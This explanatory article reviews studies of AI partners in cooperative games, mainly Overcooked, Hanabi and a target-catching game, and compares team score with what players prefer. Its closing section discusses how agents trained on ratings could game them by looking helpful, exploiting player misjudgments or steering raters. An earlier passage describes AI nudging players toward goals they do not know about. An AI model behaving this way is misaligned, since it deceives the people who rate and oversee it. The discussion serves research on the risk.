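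The comparison is less useful for satisfaction and work balance, because the statements about them referred to the game or the whole team. Someone who agreed with "I had to carry the weight to make the team better" could have been complaining about either teammate. Six statements, mainly about fluency and trust, had separate versions for human and AI teammates, such as "AI teammates were trustworthy."

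The study also had no all-human teams, so it can't show whether replacing the agent with a third person would have raised the score or made the game more enjoyable.

### Did players resent being steered?

There's no clear sign that players felt pushed into a particular way of playing, but Sheng and Paleja's study wasn't designed to find out. Nobody told players how the agents worked or asked them whether an agent had influenced their play in this way. The closest statements were about feeling frustrated and having to change one's own actions to account for the AI, but Sheng and Paleja report these only as part of broader averages.

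It isn't clear how much IBTS steered people. Sheng and Paleja could calculate *Q* throughout the human games and check whether it rose more with IBTS than with MEP. If it did, the separate answers about frustration would be much more informative. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that an agent like this could disrupt coordination between people or encourage efficient habits that some players don't want.

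People may object less when steering helps them get something they want. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, a study of a different task, found that people accepted AI teammates that used their influence over shared resources to help people with their own goals. In the cooking game, everyone wants more soup, but a player who also wants to deliver it might resent an agent that always leaves them to handle the onions.

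An AI partner can also steer players toward a goal they don't know about. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* describes an earlier cooking-game study in which teams earned double points under rules only the AI knew. In one version, the bonus applied when the human served the food, so the AI had to nudge the human into serving. Asking players how they felt before and after they learned the rule would help separate dislike of the partner's behavior from dislike of being manipulated.

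### Does the label matter?

No published cooking-game study seems to have kept the partner's play the same and changed only whether players thought it was human. Without one, we can't tell how much of the trust gap comes from the label. These invented trust ratings show the problem:

| Who is really playing | Players think it's human | Players think it's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Agent | 3.8 | 3.4 |

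Sheng and Paleja's study compares only the top-left and bottom-right cells. In this example, those cells differ by one point, with 0.6 points coming from how the partner plays and 0.4 from the label. They would have the same ratings if the whole difference came from either one.

*Two Many Cooks* (Rosero, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned experiment using the commercial game *Overcooked 2*. About 102 experienced players would play online with a member of the research team, who would pose as an AI for some and play as a human teammate for others. Players would give spoken commands, and the teammate could reply only with the game's emoticons. The researchers expected communication and scores to be worse with the supposed AI. They don't appear to have published any results.

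A weakness of the plan is that the teammate would apparently know which role they were playing. A teammate trying to act like an AI could unintentionally carry out fewer of the player's commands, and the share carried out is one of the main measures. It would be better if only the person briefing the players knew which label they had received.

Studies of other tasks suggest that a partner's label can help or hurt performance. In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, people who thought a teammate was artificial performed worse overall than those who thought it was human, but better on the hardest task. Rosero and colleagues also cite research in which, when researchers presented an autonomous agent as a teammate instead of a tool, people communicated with it more and their teams did better.

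Labeling a partner as a bot may also affect whether people choose it. Jiang (2025) ran three experiments with 975 people in a game where players communicated and then selected partners. The bots were more helpful than the humans, but when their identity was hidden, people didn't favor them and often mistook bots' behavior for humans' and humans' for bots'. Revealing which partners were bots made people less likely to choose them at first. A cooking agent labeled as AI could face the same disadvantage before play begins.

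## Do other cooperative games show the same gap between score and preference?

In other cooperative games, too, players' preferences don't always match their scores. In the card game Hanabi, players clearly preferred one of two partners although their scores with the two didn't differ significantly, and a few rejected a partner with whom they had scored far more points. In a game about catching moving targets, players avoided an agent that ignored what they were doing, even though its teams scored about as well as any others.

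### Why hints need conventions

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards from a deck of 50 cards, which come in five colors and are numbered 1 to 5. The pair builds one pile per color in ascending order and scores the top number on each pile, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one color or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding returns a token, and the third wrong play ends the game.

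Suppose only the 1 has been played on the red pile, and you hold a red 2. Your partner tells you that one of your cards is red. If you can't see any other red cards, nine are unaccounted for and only two of them are 2s, so the hint, taken literally, gives you a 22% chance of playing correctly. But if you both understand a hint about a single card to mean "play this now", you can play it with confidence. If your partner means that but you don't know it, you may throw the card away.

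### A partner that scored well and annoyed people

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI partners. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. The other agent learned the game with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method for zero-shot coordination. Other-Play shuffles the colors during training so that two agents can't give a red hint a private meaning. Siu and colleagues expected players to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

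Twenty-nine people each played three games with one agent and three with the other, in a balanced order and without knowing which was which. Players rated 12 statements after each game and compared the two agents at the end.

The agents' scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.709), but players preferred SmartBot. They said that they trusted it more, understood it better, and found it more reliable, and that it was the better Hanabi player. They were divided only on the question about mental workload.

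Four players with high scores show how far preference can depart from points:

| Player | Points in three games with Other-Play | Points in three games with SmartBot | Preference, from 1 (Other-Play) to 7 (SmartBot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |

Player 20 scored twice as many points with the Other-Play agent but still strongly preferred SmartBot. In the FCP study, the agent with the highest average score was also the favorite, but averages can't show whether any individual preferred a lower-scoring agent. Siu and colleagues chose these players for their scores, though, so we can't assume that the other 25 were as indifferent to points.

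They also had little financial reason to care. Each participant received a $10 gift card, and only the highest scorer got another $50. With 29 equally good players, that prize was worth an average of $1.72 to each of them.

### Were the scores really equal?

A *p* value of 0.709 doesn't show that the two agents were equally good. For ten of the 29 players, total scores with the two agents differed by at least 17 points. If the differences followed a bell curve centered on zero, their standard deviation was about 18 points, and the margin of error for the average difference was about seven points. Each total covers three games, so the margin is a little more than two points per game in either direction.

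SmartBot might therefore have been slightly better or worse than the Other-Play agent. An advantage of two points out of 25 might make some players prefer SmartBot, but can't account for the four players in the table.

The score was also only weakly related to what players thought of each game. Its correlation with ratings of "The team is playing well" was 0.275, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in those ratings. It had no significant correlation with ratings of how well the agent was playing. Any halo effect from the score was therefore weak. But players may still have formed a general opinion of each agent from how it treated their hints, and then answered every question accordingly.

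Their comments suggest that hints were the main source of frustration. One player said of the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." According to Siu and colleagues, some players reported a low workload with this agent because they had given up trying to work with it.

Other-Play can't prevent every private convention. Shuffling the colors stops a red hint from having a special meaning, but color hints in general can still have one. Siu and colleagues mention that some Other-Play agents use any color hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card in the partner's hand. A person would need to watch many games to work that out.

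The study compared one learned agent with one rule-based agent, so we can't tell from it whether people prefer rule-based agents in general. A learned agent might have done much better if it had followed familiar human conventions, and strange rules might have made a rule-based agent do just as badly as the learned agent did.

### Experts disliked it more

Siu and colleagues asked players to rate their own experience with Hanabi from 1 to 7. They classed the 19 who answered 6 or 7 as experts and the other ten as novices. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same, but experts rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. Novices rated the two agents similarly.

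These comparisons treat the three games with each agent as independent, although the same person rated all three. This matters less here than in some of the cooking studies. Even if each player had given identical ratings after all three games, correcting for this would reduce *t* for mutual understanding, teamwork and comfort from 5.1–5.9 to 2.9–3.4, which is still significant with 29 people.

Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is hard with a partner whose moves don't fit them. As support, they note that experience correlated significantly with score only when people played with SmartBot. But the correlations were 0.247 with SmartBot and 0.188 with the Other-Play agent, which are too close to show that experience mattered more with one than the other.

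The ratings are better evidence. An expert who gives a hint expects a particular response and notices when it doesn't come, while a novice may have no firm expectation. Still, experts chose to play a lot of Hanabi, so they may differ from novices in other ways, such as how seriously they take the game.

### Predicting preference without asking people

If the score is a poor guide to preference, developers need something else to measure while they train an agent. Siu and colleagues proposed positive signalling and positive listening. Roughly, an agent shows positive signalling when its messages carry information about what it sees or plans, and positive listening when the messages it receives change what it does. An agent that discards the card you just pointed out may score poorly on listening, and a program can check this without human players.

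A 2025 follow-up with 241 participants found that the score may only weakly predict which AI teammates people prefer, and that measures from information theory and game theory may predict preference better. If that holds up, developers could eventually include such a measure in the training reward instead of asking people about every version of an agent.

How far to trust a result like this depends on the number of agents as well as the number of participants. More participants make each agent's average rating more precise, but a correlation between agents' properties and their popularity has only one data point per agent. With ten agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for trying several measures. A measure that predicted the popularity of new agents would be much more convincing.

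### Five versions of one agent

Hanabi partners can differ in many ways, so it is hard to say what players liked about SmartBot. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided this problem by starting with a single program and changing one or two of its behaviors at a time.

In their game, a person and an agent move around a circular area and catch targets that drift across it in straight lines. Each target is worth up to 15 points and disappears when a player catches it or it reaches the edge. The person clicks on a target, and the game steers them to it. Markers show which target each player is going for. The screen shows the team score and how much each player has contributed.

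All five agents plan a sequence of up to three catches, but they treat the person differently:

- **Ignorant** goes after the most valuable sequence, whatever the person is doing.
- **Omit** skips the target the person has clicked on and any others the person will catch on the way.
- **Divide** does the same, and also keeps to the half of the area away from the person.
- **Delay** behaves like Omit, but waits before choosing its next target for about as long as the person usually does.
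- **Bottom-Feeder** also behaves like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets.

The analysis covered 287 people recruited through Prolific, who each received a flat $5. Each person played with two of the five agents, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15. At each density, after playing with both agents, they rated each one on eight statements and chose which they preferred. The agents changed color between densities so that players would judge them afresh.

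This table shows how often players chose each agent over whichever other agent they had met:

| Agent | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

Players liked Ignorant least at both densities, although its teams had the highest average score with few targets and scored about as well as Omit's with many. It got those points partly at the person's expense, since people caught less with Ignorant than with any other agent when there were few targets.

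Leaving the person's targets alone made an agent much more popular, with little effect on the team's score. The cleanest comparison is between Omit and Ignorant, which differ only in that Omit does this. About 29 people compared the two, and 82% preferred Omit with few targets and 71% with many. Omit's teams scored slightly lower with few targets and slightly higher with many.

An agent can be considerate in a way people like without being the best choice for a high score. Mayer and colleagues recommend Ignorant or Omit to anyone who mainly wants a high team score, and Bottom-Feeder or Omit to anyone who wants players to like the agent when targets are scarce. People enjoy having Bottom-Feeder leave them the good targets, but a designer who wants points wouldn't choose that behavior.

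The number of targets also changed which agent people liked best. When there were plenty, Bottom-Feeder dropped from first place to fourth, perhaps because players could see it chasing nearly worthless targets while better ones drifted away. Divide rose from fourth to first. An agent that keeps its distance still has enough to do when there are plenty of targets in each half.

### What predicted the choices

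Mayer and colleagues then asked which features of a round predicted the choice between two agents, X and Y. Their model is

log(*P*(choose X) ÷ *P*(choose Y)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁(*X*₁ − *Y*₁) + *β*₂(*X*₂ − *Y*₂) + …

Each bracket is the difference between the agents on one feature, such as the person's score, and each *β* is how much that difference matters. The first term, *β*₀, allows for any tendency to favor whichever agent came first. For example, one feature is "steals", which are catches of targets the person had marked first. Its coefficient is −0.745 with few targets, so if two agents are otherwise equal and X is one unit higher on steals, the chance of choosing X drops from 50% to 32%.

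For each feature, the analysis gives a Bayes factor, which compares how well models with and without that feature fit the data. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as likely under models that include the feature, and a value near 1 means they are about equally likely either way.

| Feature of the round | Bayes factor, few targets | Bayes factor, many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 1.2 | 1.3 |
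| Agent's score | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Difference between their scores | 7.1 | 272 |
| Steals by the agent | 8,102 | 2.5 |
| Crossed paths | 1.0 | 0.6 |

People tended to reject agents whose score was far from their own and, at least when targets were scarce, agents that stole targets. Mayer and colleagues conclude that the scores themselves didn't drive preference, but their data leave that question open. By the paper's own standard, a Bayes factor has to fall below one third to count as moderate evidence against an effect, and none of the four values for scores does.

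The five features together predicted 62% of choices correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The eight ratings predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many. It isn't surprising that the ratings did better, because players gave them just before choosing, and one of the statements they rated, "The bot was fun to play with", is close to asking which agent they preferred.

### Do people dislike unequal contributions?

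Mayer and colleagues interpret the effect of the score difference as inequality aversion, a preference for partners who contribute about as much as you do. They think people want to contribute meaningfully to the team and resent a partner that leaves them little to do.

Here is an invented pair of rounds that shows why this is hard to prove:

| | Agent's points | Person's points | Team score | Difference |
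|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round with agent X | 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Round with agent Y | 50 | 40 | 90 | 10 |

Someone who dislikes inequality will choose Y, but so will someone who just wants more points of their own or hates losing to a computer. Whenever the agent is ahead, the difference in scores equals the agent's score minus the person's, so the three motives are hard to separate with a regression.

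Rounds in which the person is ahead can help show whether people want equality or want to win. In these rounds, a person who wants equality should prefer an agent that catches more, while a person who wants to win should be happy to stay ahead. Mayer and colleagues report that being ahead of the agent put people off less than being behind it. This suggests that being outscored was a large part of the problem, though people may also care somewhat about equality.

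The display may have encouraged this by showing two separate scores, which can easily lead a player to treat the game as a race. Several participants described the agent they rejected as a competitor, and one wrote that the agent they preferred "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate". In the standard cooking game, the pair earns one shared score, so a player would have to track who delivered each soup to make the same comparison.

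People may also care less about fair shares with a computer than with another person. In a task where pairs divided up moving objects to track, people preferred an equal split with a human partner but not with a computer. Hiding the individual scores from half the players in the target game would show how much of their preference for agents that leave them more to catch comes from seeing those scores. If the preference remained without the scores, that would support the idea that players want a meaningful share of the work.

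### Is the gap really wider in Hanabi?

The gap between score and preference seems wider in Hanabi than in cooking games, where the best-scoring agent is usually also the favorite. Part of this difference comes from which agents the researchers compared. The two Hanabi agents scored about the same, so players' clear preference between them must have come from something other than score. Cooking studies often include an agent that barely functions with people, and its poor play is enough to explain why players reject it. The closest cooking equivalent to the Hanabi comparison is the pair of agents in the FCP study that scored about the same, and players clearly preferred one of those too.

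This explanation works less well for the four players who turned down a much better score, so it's worth looking at how the games differ.

| | Cooking game | Hanabi | Target game |
|---|---|---|---|
| How partners show their plans | Visible movement | Hints and plays that need interpreting | Visible movement and markers |
| Timing | Usually real time | Turns | Real time |
| Experience of the players | Often beginners | Mostly self-rated experts | New to the game |
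| Pay for points | Often | One prize for the top scorer | None |

The most important difference between the games is probably how much they rely on conventions. In a kitchen, a player can see an agent walking clockwise and step aside without knowing why it does so. In Hanabi, a player who misreads the agent's hints can't work around it, because those hints are the main source of information about their own cards. Conventions matter least in the target game, where markers show where each agent is heading. Players there rated all five agents about equally on "I understood the bot's intentions" but strongly preferred some to others. This fits the finding in the kitchen that displaying an agent's settings made it more predictable but not clearly more enjoyable.

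Besides the markers, a rule about switching plans helped keep those agents easy to follow. In pilot tests, people found the agent erratic when it switched targets too readily and rigid when it hardly ever switched, so Mayer and colleagues made all five agents keep their current plan unless a new one was at least 20% better. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how people would react to a truly unpredictable partner in that game.

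Turns could widen the gap by making bad moves more noticeable. A cook who leaves an onion on the counter may have walked off by the time the agent ignores it. A Hanabi player has nothing to do during the agent's turn except watch, so they will notice if it discards a card they just used a hint on. Players also have time to wonder what each move meant, and the session lasted one and a half to two and a half hours. But turns alone can't explain the gap, because novices watched the same kind of play and didn't rate the Other-Play agent lower than SmartBot.

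Experience is therefore also a plausible explanation. About two thirds of the Hanabi players rated themselves as experts, whereas more than half the players in the COLE study had never played *Overcooked*. If Siu and colleagues had recruited only novices, they might have found little or no gap. Cooking studies with beginners could miss complaints that experienced players would make, such as that an agent ignores the usual way of dividing the work.

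Pay may matter too. Players in the FCP study earned money for each soup, while those in the target game received a flat payment and could choose the pleasant partner without earning less. But the players who tested CoMeDi were also paid a flat amount, and their willingness to play again still followed the score, so pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The Hanabi and target studies did not separate the effects of these differences. Siu and colleagues measured experience but did not vary it, and Mayer and colleagues changed no feature of the game except the number of targets. A study could separate the effect of conventions from that of general experience by teaching Hanabi to beginners, giving half of them a short lesson in the usual human conventions and letting everyone practice for the same time. If only the group that had the lesson came to dislike the Other-Play agent, the likely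 reason would be that the agent breaks those conventions.

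## Does training for team reward produce partners people want?

Training for team reward produces partners people want to the extent that the things people dislike also reduce the number of soups the team delivers. Many of them do, so an agent that scores well with all sorts of partners tends to be popular too. But this kind of training doesn't discourage behavior that annoys a player without lowering the score, and the agent may annoy a player a lot if that yields one more soup.

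Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) tries to do better by training the agent with partners that have their own preferences. Players preferred HSP in four of five kitchens, including two where it scored no higher than the other agents. No published study seems to have trained a cooking agent on ratings from the people who played with it, or asked players what they thought of an agent trained to keep players' options open.

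### The argument against training for score

Suppose a player cares about making soup and also about not being blocked. The value of a round to that player is

*U* = *S* − *cB*

where *S* is the number of soups, *B* is the number of times the partner blocks the player, and *c* is the fraction of a soup the player would give up to avoid one blocking. Training for team reward maximizes only the average of *S*.

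If two strategies both average six soups, but one has two blockings and the other has 12, training for team reward favors neither. Any player with *c* above zero would choose the first.

Training can also pick the wrong partner outright. In an invented two-minute round, partner A makes 7 soups with 12 blockings and partner B makes 6 soups with 2. Training favors A. The player prefers B if

6 − 2*c* > 7 − 12*c*

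which means *c* has to be above 0.1.

| Cost of one blocking, in soups | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

At the FCP study's rate of 10 cents per soup, a *c* of 0.1 is one cent per blocking. A player might plausibly pay a cent to avoid walking into the same partner again. The same argument applies to other annoyances, such as never getting to deliver a soup.

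### How much the score already covers

The argument is weaker than it looks, because *S* already reflects the time lost to blocking, and *c* covers only the annoyance that remains. A pair that makes seven soups in two minutes needs about 17 seconds per soup, so a blocking that holds both cooks up for four seconds loses them almost a quarter of a soup. With ten fewer blockings, they would make over two more soups. Partner A can stay ahead only if whatever causes the blockings, such as always taking the shortest route, saves more time than the blockings waste.

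An agent learns to avoid these delays if its practice partners get in its way as people do. Strouse and colleagues rewarded FCP only for soup, but it moved more than agents trained with less varied partners, and more players preferred it. CECP was not rewarded for courtesy either, but players told Zhang and colleagues that it got in their way less than the other five agents did.

However, a faster player's time adds more to the team's score. Suppose an agent needs 20 seconds of work to make a soup and a beginner needs 60. Four seconds of the agent's time are then worth 0.2 soups, but four seconds of the beginner's are worth only 0.07. If they meet in a corridor and one has to wait, the team always scores more when the beginner waits. An agent that practices with clumsy partners could learn to make them wait.

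Speed causes a similar problem. In early trials, Yu and colleagues found that people commonly felt uncomfortable when the agent was much faster and left them little to contribute, so they inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's steps. Training for score would not have produced these pauses. The discomfort fits Mayer and colleagues' finding that people in the target game preferred teammates that let them contribute.

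### How HSP works

Each of HSP's practice partners gets a hidden reward, which is a weighted sum of events in the kitchen:

*R* = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …

Each *φ* records whether an event happened, and each *w* is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The partner learns to maximize this reward while playing with a second agent that wants the ordinary points. Yu and colleagues drew the weights at random from short lists. These are the lists for the kitchens that have only onions:

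| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Picking up a finished soup | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| Earning the game's own points | 0, 1 |

The lists allow 216 combinations. For example, a partner might get 10 for taking an onion, −10 for putting one in a pot and nothing for anything else. Taking an onion and cooking it earns a total of zero, but taking one and leaving it on a counter earns 10, so this partner will tend to leave onions around the kitchen. A good teammate would collect and cook them.

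Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed way of playing has a hidden reward that can explain it. This doesn't show that these lists of events cover how real people play, because the proof applies only to players who don't adapt and allows any reward, not just a weighted sum of a few events.

Different weights often lead to the same behavior, so HSP filters the partners. It counts how often each partner causes each event, then measures how far apart two partners are:

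distance = sum over events of (difference in counts ÷ highest count for any partner)

If one partner puts 12 onions in pots, another puts in none and nobody puts in more than 12, that event adds 1 to the distance between the first two. The program starts with a random partner and keeps adding the one with the greatest total distance from those already chosen, until it has 18 of the original 36. When Yu and colleagues skipped this filtering and kept all 36, the final agent's score with an imitation human in Coordination Ring fell from about 160 to 139.

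The pool also includes 18 ordinary MEP partners, which are rewarded only for soup. The final agent trains with all 36 partners and remembers the round so far, so it can infer its partner's goal.

The final agent is still rewarded with the game's points, not its partner's hidden ones, so it learns to accommodate a partner's preferences when that produces soup. Blocking isn't on the list of events either, so no practice partner loses points directly for being blocked. HSP can therefore handle a player with unusual goals, but it would still choose partner A's strategy over partner B's.

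### A kitchen with two recipes

Distant Tomato is the kitchen where FCP ruins a player's tomato soup by adding onions. Onion and tomato soup are each worth 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is faster overall.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, HSP averaged 278 points and the other agents averaged between 16 and 23.

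The designers' choice of rewards also gave HSP some help. In the final stage of training in this kitchen, all the agents earned extra points for fetching and adding tomatoes that a soup needed, and lost 15 points for putting a tomato in an empty pot. By the end of training, these bonuses and penalties had faded to zero in the other kitchens but only to half strength in this one, so the reward here wasn't purely the team score. The bonuses would have done little for FCP, since its practice partners didn't start tomato soups.

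### What players thought of HSP

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, over 90% of whom had never played *Overcooked*, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with four agents for as long as they liked, commented on the agents and ranked them by how much they helped. The agents were HSP, FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, whose practice partners got a bonus for playing differently from one another. The volunteers then played 24 more games, aiming for the highest possible score.

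This table gives the average points in the second stage, combining the two starting positions:

| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP led by about one soup in Counter Circuit and three in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots. Most players in Many Orders said the other agents ignored the middle pot, even when the players tried to use it. HSP took 5.6 soups per game from that pot, and the other agents took about two or fewer.

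The four agents scored about the same in the other three kitchens, but players still strongly preferred HSP in two of them. In Distant Tomato, players commonly called HSP the best partner even though it had the lowest average score, less than one soup behind FCP's.

These players may still have ranked the agents by score, but by scores from the free rounds. They gave their rankings after free play, when a player who wanted to cook tomatoes would have seen FCP ruin the soup and HSP help finish it. In the second stage, the same player could switch to onions, which all the agents handle well. Yu and colleagues don't report scores from the free rounds. The study is therefore good evidence that people like a partner that helps them play their own way, but it doesn't show that they would accept fewer soups to have one.

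Teams with HSP may have lost some points because the agent let players do what they wanted. In Distant Tomato, HSP averaged 340 points when players favored onions but only 319 overall, while FCP averaged 344 with those players and 336 overall. Players may have made more tomato soups with HSP because it cooperated, and those soups take longer. The number of tomato games with each agent would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give it.

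Each kitchen also had only 12 players. If nine of the 12 prefer one agent to another, its margin is 50 percentage points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two agents were equally popular. The agreement across four kitchens is more convincing than the result from any one kitchen.

### Blocking and passing

In Coordination Ring, the volunteers' most common annoyance was blocking. After filling a pot, FCP and TrajDiv tended to pick up a plate and wait beside the pot. They didn't move when the player needed to get past, or take another route when the player was in their way. Yu and colleagues report that HSP was the only agent that made way.

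Yet this was the one kitchen where players ranked another agent, MEP, above HSP, although the two scored almost the same there. If this copy of MEP always went counterclockwise, as the one in the COLE study did, some players may have found it easier to work with than a partner that changed direction. With only 12 volunteers, chance could also explain the ranking.

In Counter Circuit, HSP passed onions over the central counter more often than the other agents did. Yu and colleagues say on their project website that it was the only agent that could both pass and receive onions this way, though it tended to leave the onion side after passing three.

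The later study that counted handovers found nearly the opposite. In that study, HSP scored zero with a scripted partner that put onions on the central counter. In Yu and colleagues' test with a similar script, HSP averaged 148 points and MEP averaged 111. The two studies may have used differently trained copies of HSP, or the scripts may have differed in an important way. Either way, players' good opinion of one copy of HSP may not apply to another.

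### Training on what players say they prefer

A more direct solution is to learn *U* from players and train the agent on that. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two recorded stretches of play and says which they prefer, and a program looks for a reward that explains the answers. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, apply this method to teams of one person and one agent. The usual formula is

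*P*(prefer B to A) = e^*U*(B) ÷ (e^*U*(A) + e^*U*(B))

If each blocking offsets 0.2 soups, B is worth 5.6 and A is worth 4.6, so the formula predicts that players will choose B 73% of the time. A program can also estimate *c* from players' choices. If they choose B 73% of the time and each soup is worth one unit, *c* must be 0.2. To check that a soup is worth one unit, the program would need comparisons in which the numbers of soups and blockings vary separately.

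This is harder with a partner than with an agent that works alone, because the quality of a round also depends on what the player does. Training can take millions of steps, and nobody will play for that long. The agent therefore has to simulate the player's moves, and may ask the player to judge rounds they would never have played.

Bhambri and colleagues tested the learning method on driving and simulated robot movement, not on cooking. They did have 20 people try a soup task, either following a fixed plan or adapting to the agent. Everyone succeeded with the fixed plan. When people had to adapt, they took longer to choose their next action and were more frustrated. This suggests that leaving all the adapting to the player has drawbacks that the score may not reflect, but these players weren't rating an agent that had learned from their preferences.

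*M3HF* (2025) uses human feedback to train agents for a salad-making version of the game. People watch recordings of the agents and point out coordination failures, but they don't have to wait for an agent to move out of their way, as a player would. The results are also team scores rather than players' opinions.

Strouse and colleagues suggested using human preferences to adjust agents like FCP and to decide which ones to release. They also asked how to combine the preferences of different people, which matters even in a cooking game. Suppose half the players have a *c* of 0.02 and the other half 0.3. The average is 0.16, so an agent trained on the average would play like B, though half the players would prefer A. Behavior Shaping partly avoids this problem by letting each player adjust the agent.

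### Keeping the player's options open

An agent could also try to help without learning what the player wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an agent to increase the player's empowerment, a measure of how much the player's actions affect what happens next. The paper defines empowerment as the mutual information between the player's current action and a future state of the game, which is how much you learn about one from knowing the other.

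Suppose a player in a corridor is equally likely to press forward or stand still. If the agent is in the way, the player stays in the same place whichever they choose, so their position doesn't reveal their choice and the empowerment is 0 bits. If the agent steps aside, their position does reveal it, and the empowerment is 1 bit. The agent therefore has a reason to clear the corridor even if doing so doesn't help make soup.

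The agent learns to predict future states with and without knowing the person's action. Its reward is larger when knowing the action improves the prediction. The reward also counts empowerment later in the round, so the agent may move now to give the person more influence afterwards.

In one example from Coordination Ring, the agent waits for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds one there itself, although another pot is nearly full. Some players might like a partner that follows their lead, while others wonder why it didn't finish the other soup first. Nobody has asked players about this, because the agent's partner in the example was a program that imitates people.

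The agent's scores were also low. It averaged 91 points in Cramped Room, where an agent that moved at random averaged 69, and 8.4 in Coordination Ring, where the random agent averaged 6.0. If a soup was worth the usual 20 points, the pair delivered less than one soup every two rounds on average in Coordination Ring. HSP averaged about 160 there with an imitation human, though the conditions may have differed.

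The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, but players in a cooking game mostly want to make soup. The paper also warns that preserving options can conflict with what someone wants. For example, an assistant shouldn't try to stop a couple from having a child just because they would then have fewer choices of vacation.

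The evidence that people like this kind of help comes from other tasks. An earlier method, *AvE* (2020), helped people in a user study, though the paper says that empowerment won't always be the best way to help. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), 18 people compared two programming assistants. The empowering one completed only what it was confident the person would type next and left the remaining decisions to them, and 78% thought they would enjoy it more. The reported *p* value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test of a 14 to 4 split, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

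### Would an agent learn to look helpful?

An agent trained on ratings will learn whatever raises ratings, including behavior that looks more helpful than it is. Suppose the agent has a few spare seconds and can either fetch a dish from behind the player or walk up to the player and step aside. Fetching the dish saves the player five seconds but raises the average rating by only 0.1, because few players notice. Stepping aside saves one second and raises the rating by 0.3, so training on ratings would favor it.

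Players in these studies sometimes misjudged what their partners were doing. For example, they thought an agent with no memory was adapting to them. An agent could exploit mistakes like this even if nobody intended it to.

In related work on chatbots, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. It warns that training for short-term satisfaction could therefore make assistants worse for people in the long run. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that such training has had this effect.

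An agent might also influence the person who rates it. For example, an agent trained on ratings could steer the player toward an easy delivery just before the questionnaire. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* quotes Stefanos Nikolaidis, a researcher not involved in the work it covers, as saying that the work could help detect when AI might take advantage of people.

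The question players are asked also matters. Wang and colleagues asked players to rank agents by their "cooperation ability", while Yu and colleagues asked how much the agents had helped. An agent trained on answers to the first question might try to join in every job, when some players would rather it worked alone at its own pot.

The risk seems smaller in a cooking game than with an assistant that gives advice, because a player who enjoyed the round has already got much of what they wanted. The soup count also limits how much an agent can gain by only looking helpful. Developers could reward both soups and ratings, so an agent that made a good impression but cooked badly would lose points. But if two agents made the same number of soups, the one that looked more helpful could still score higher. Asking players to rate a partner after ten rounds together instead of one would give them more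 chance to notice whether it was actually helping.
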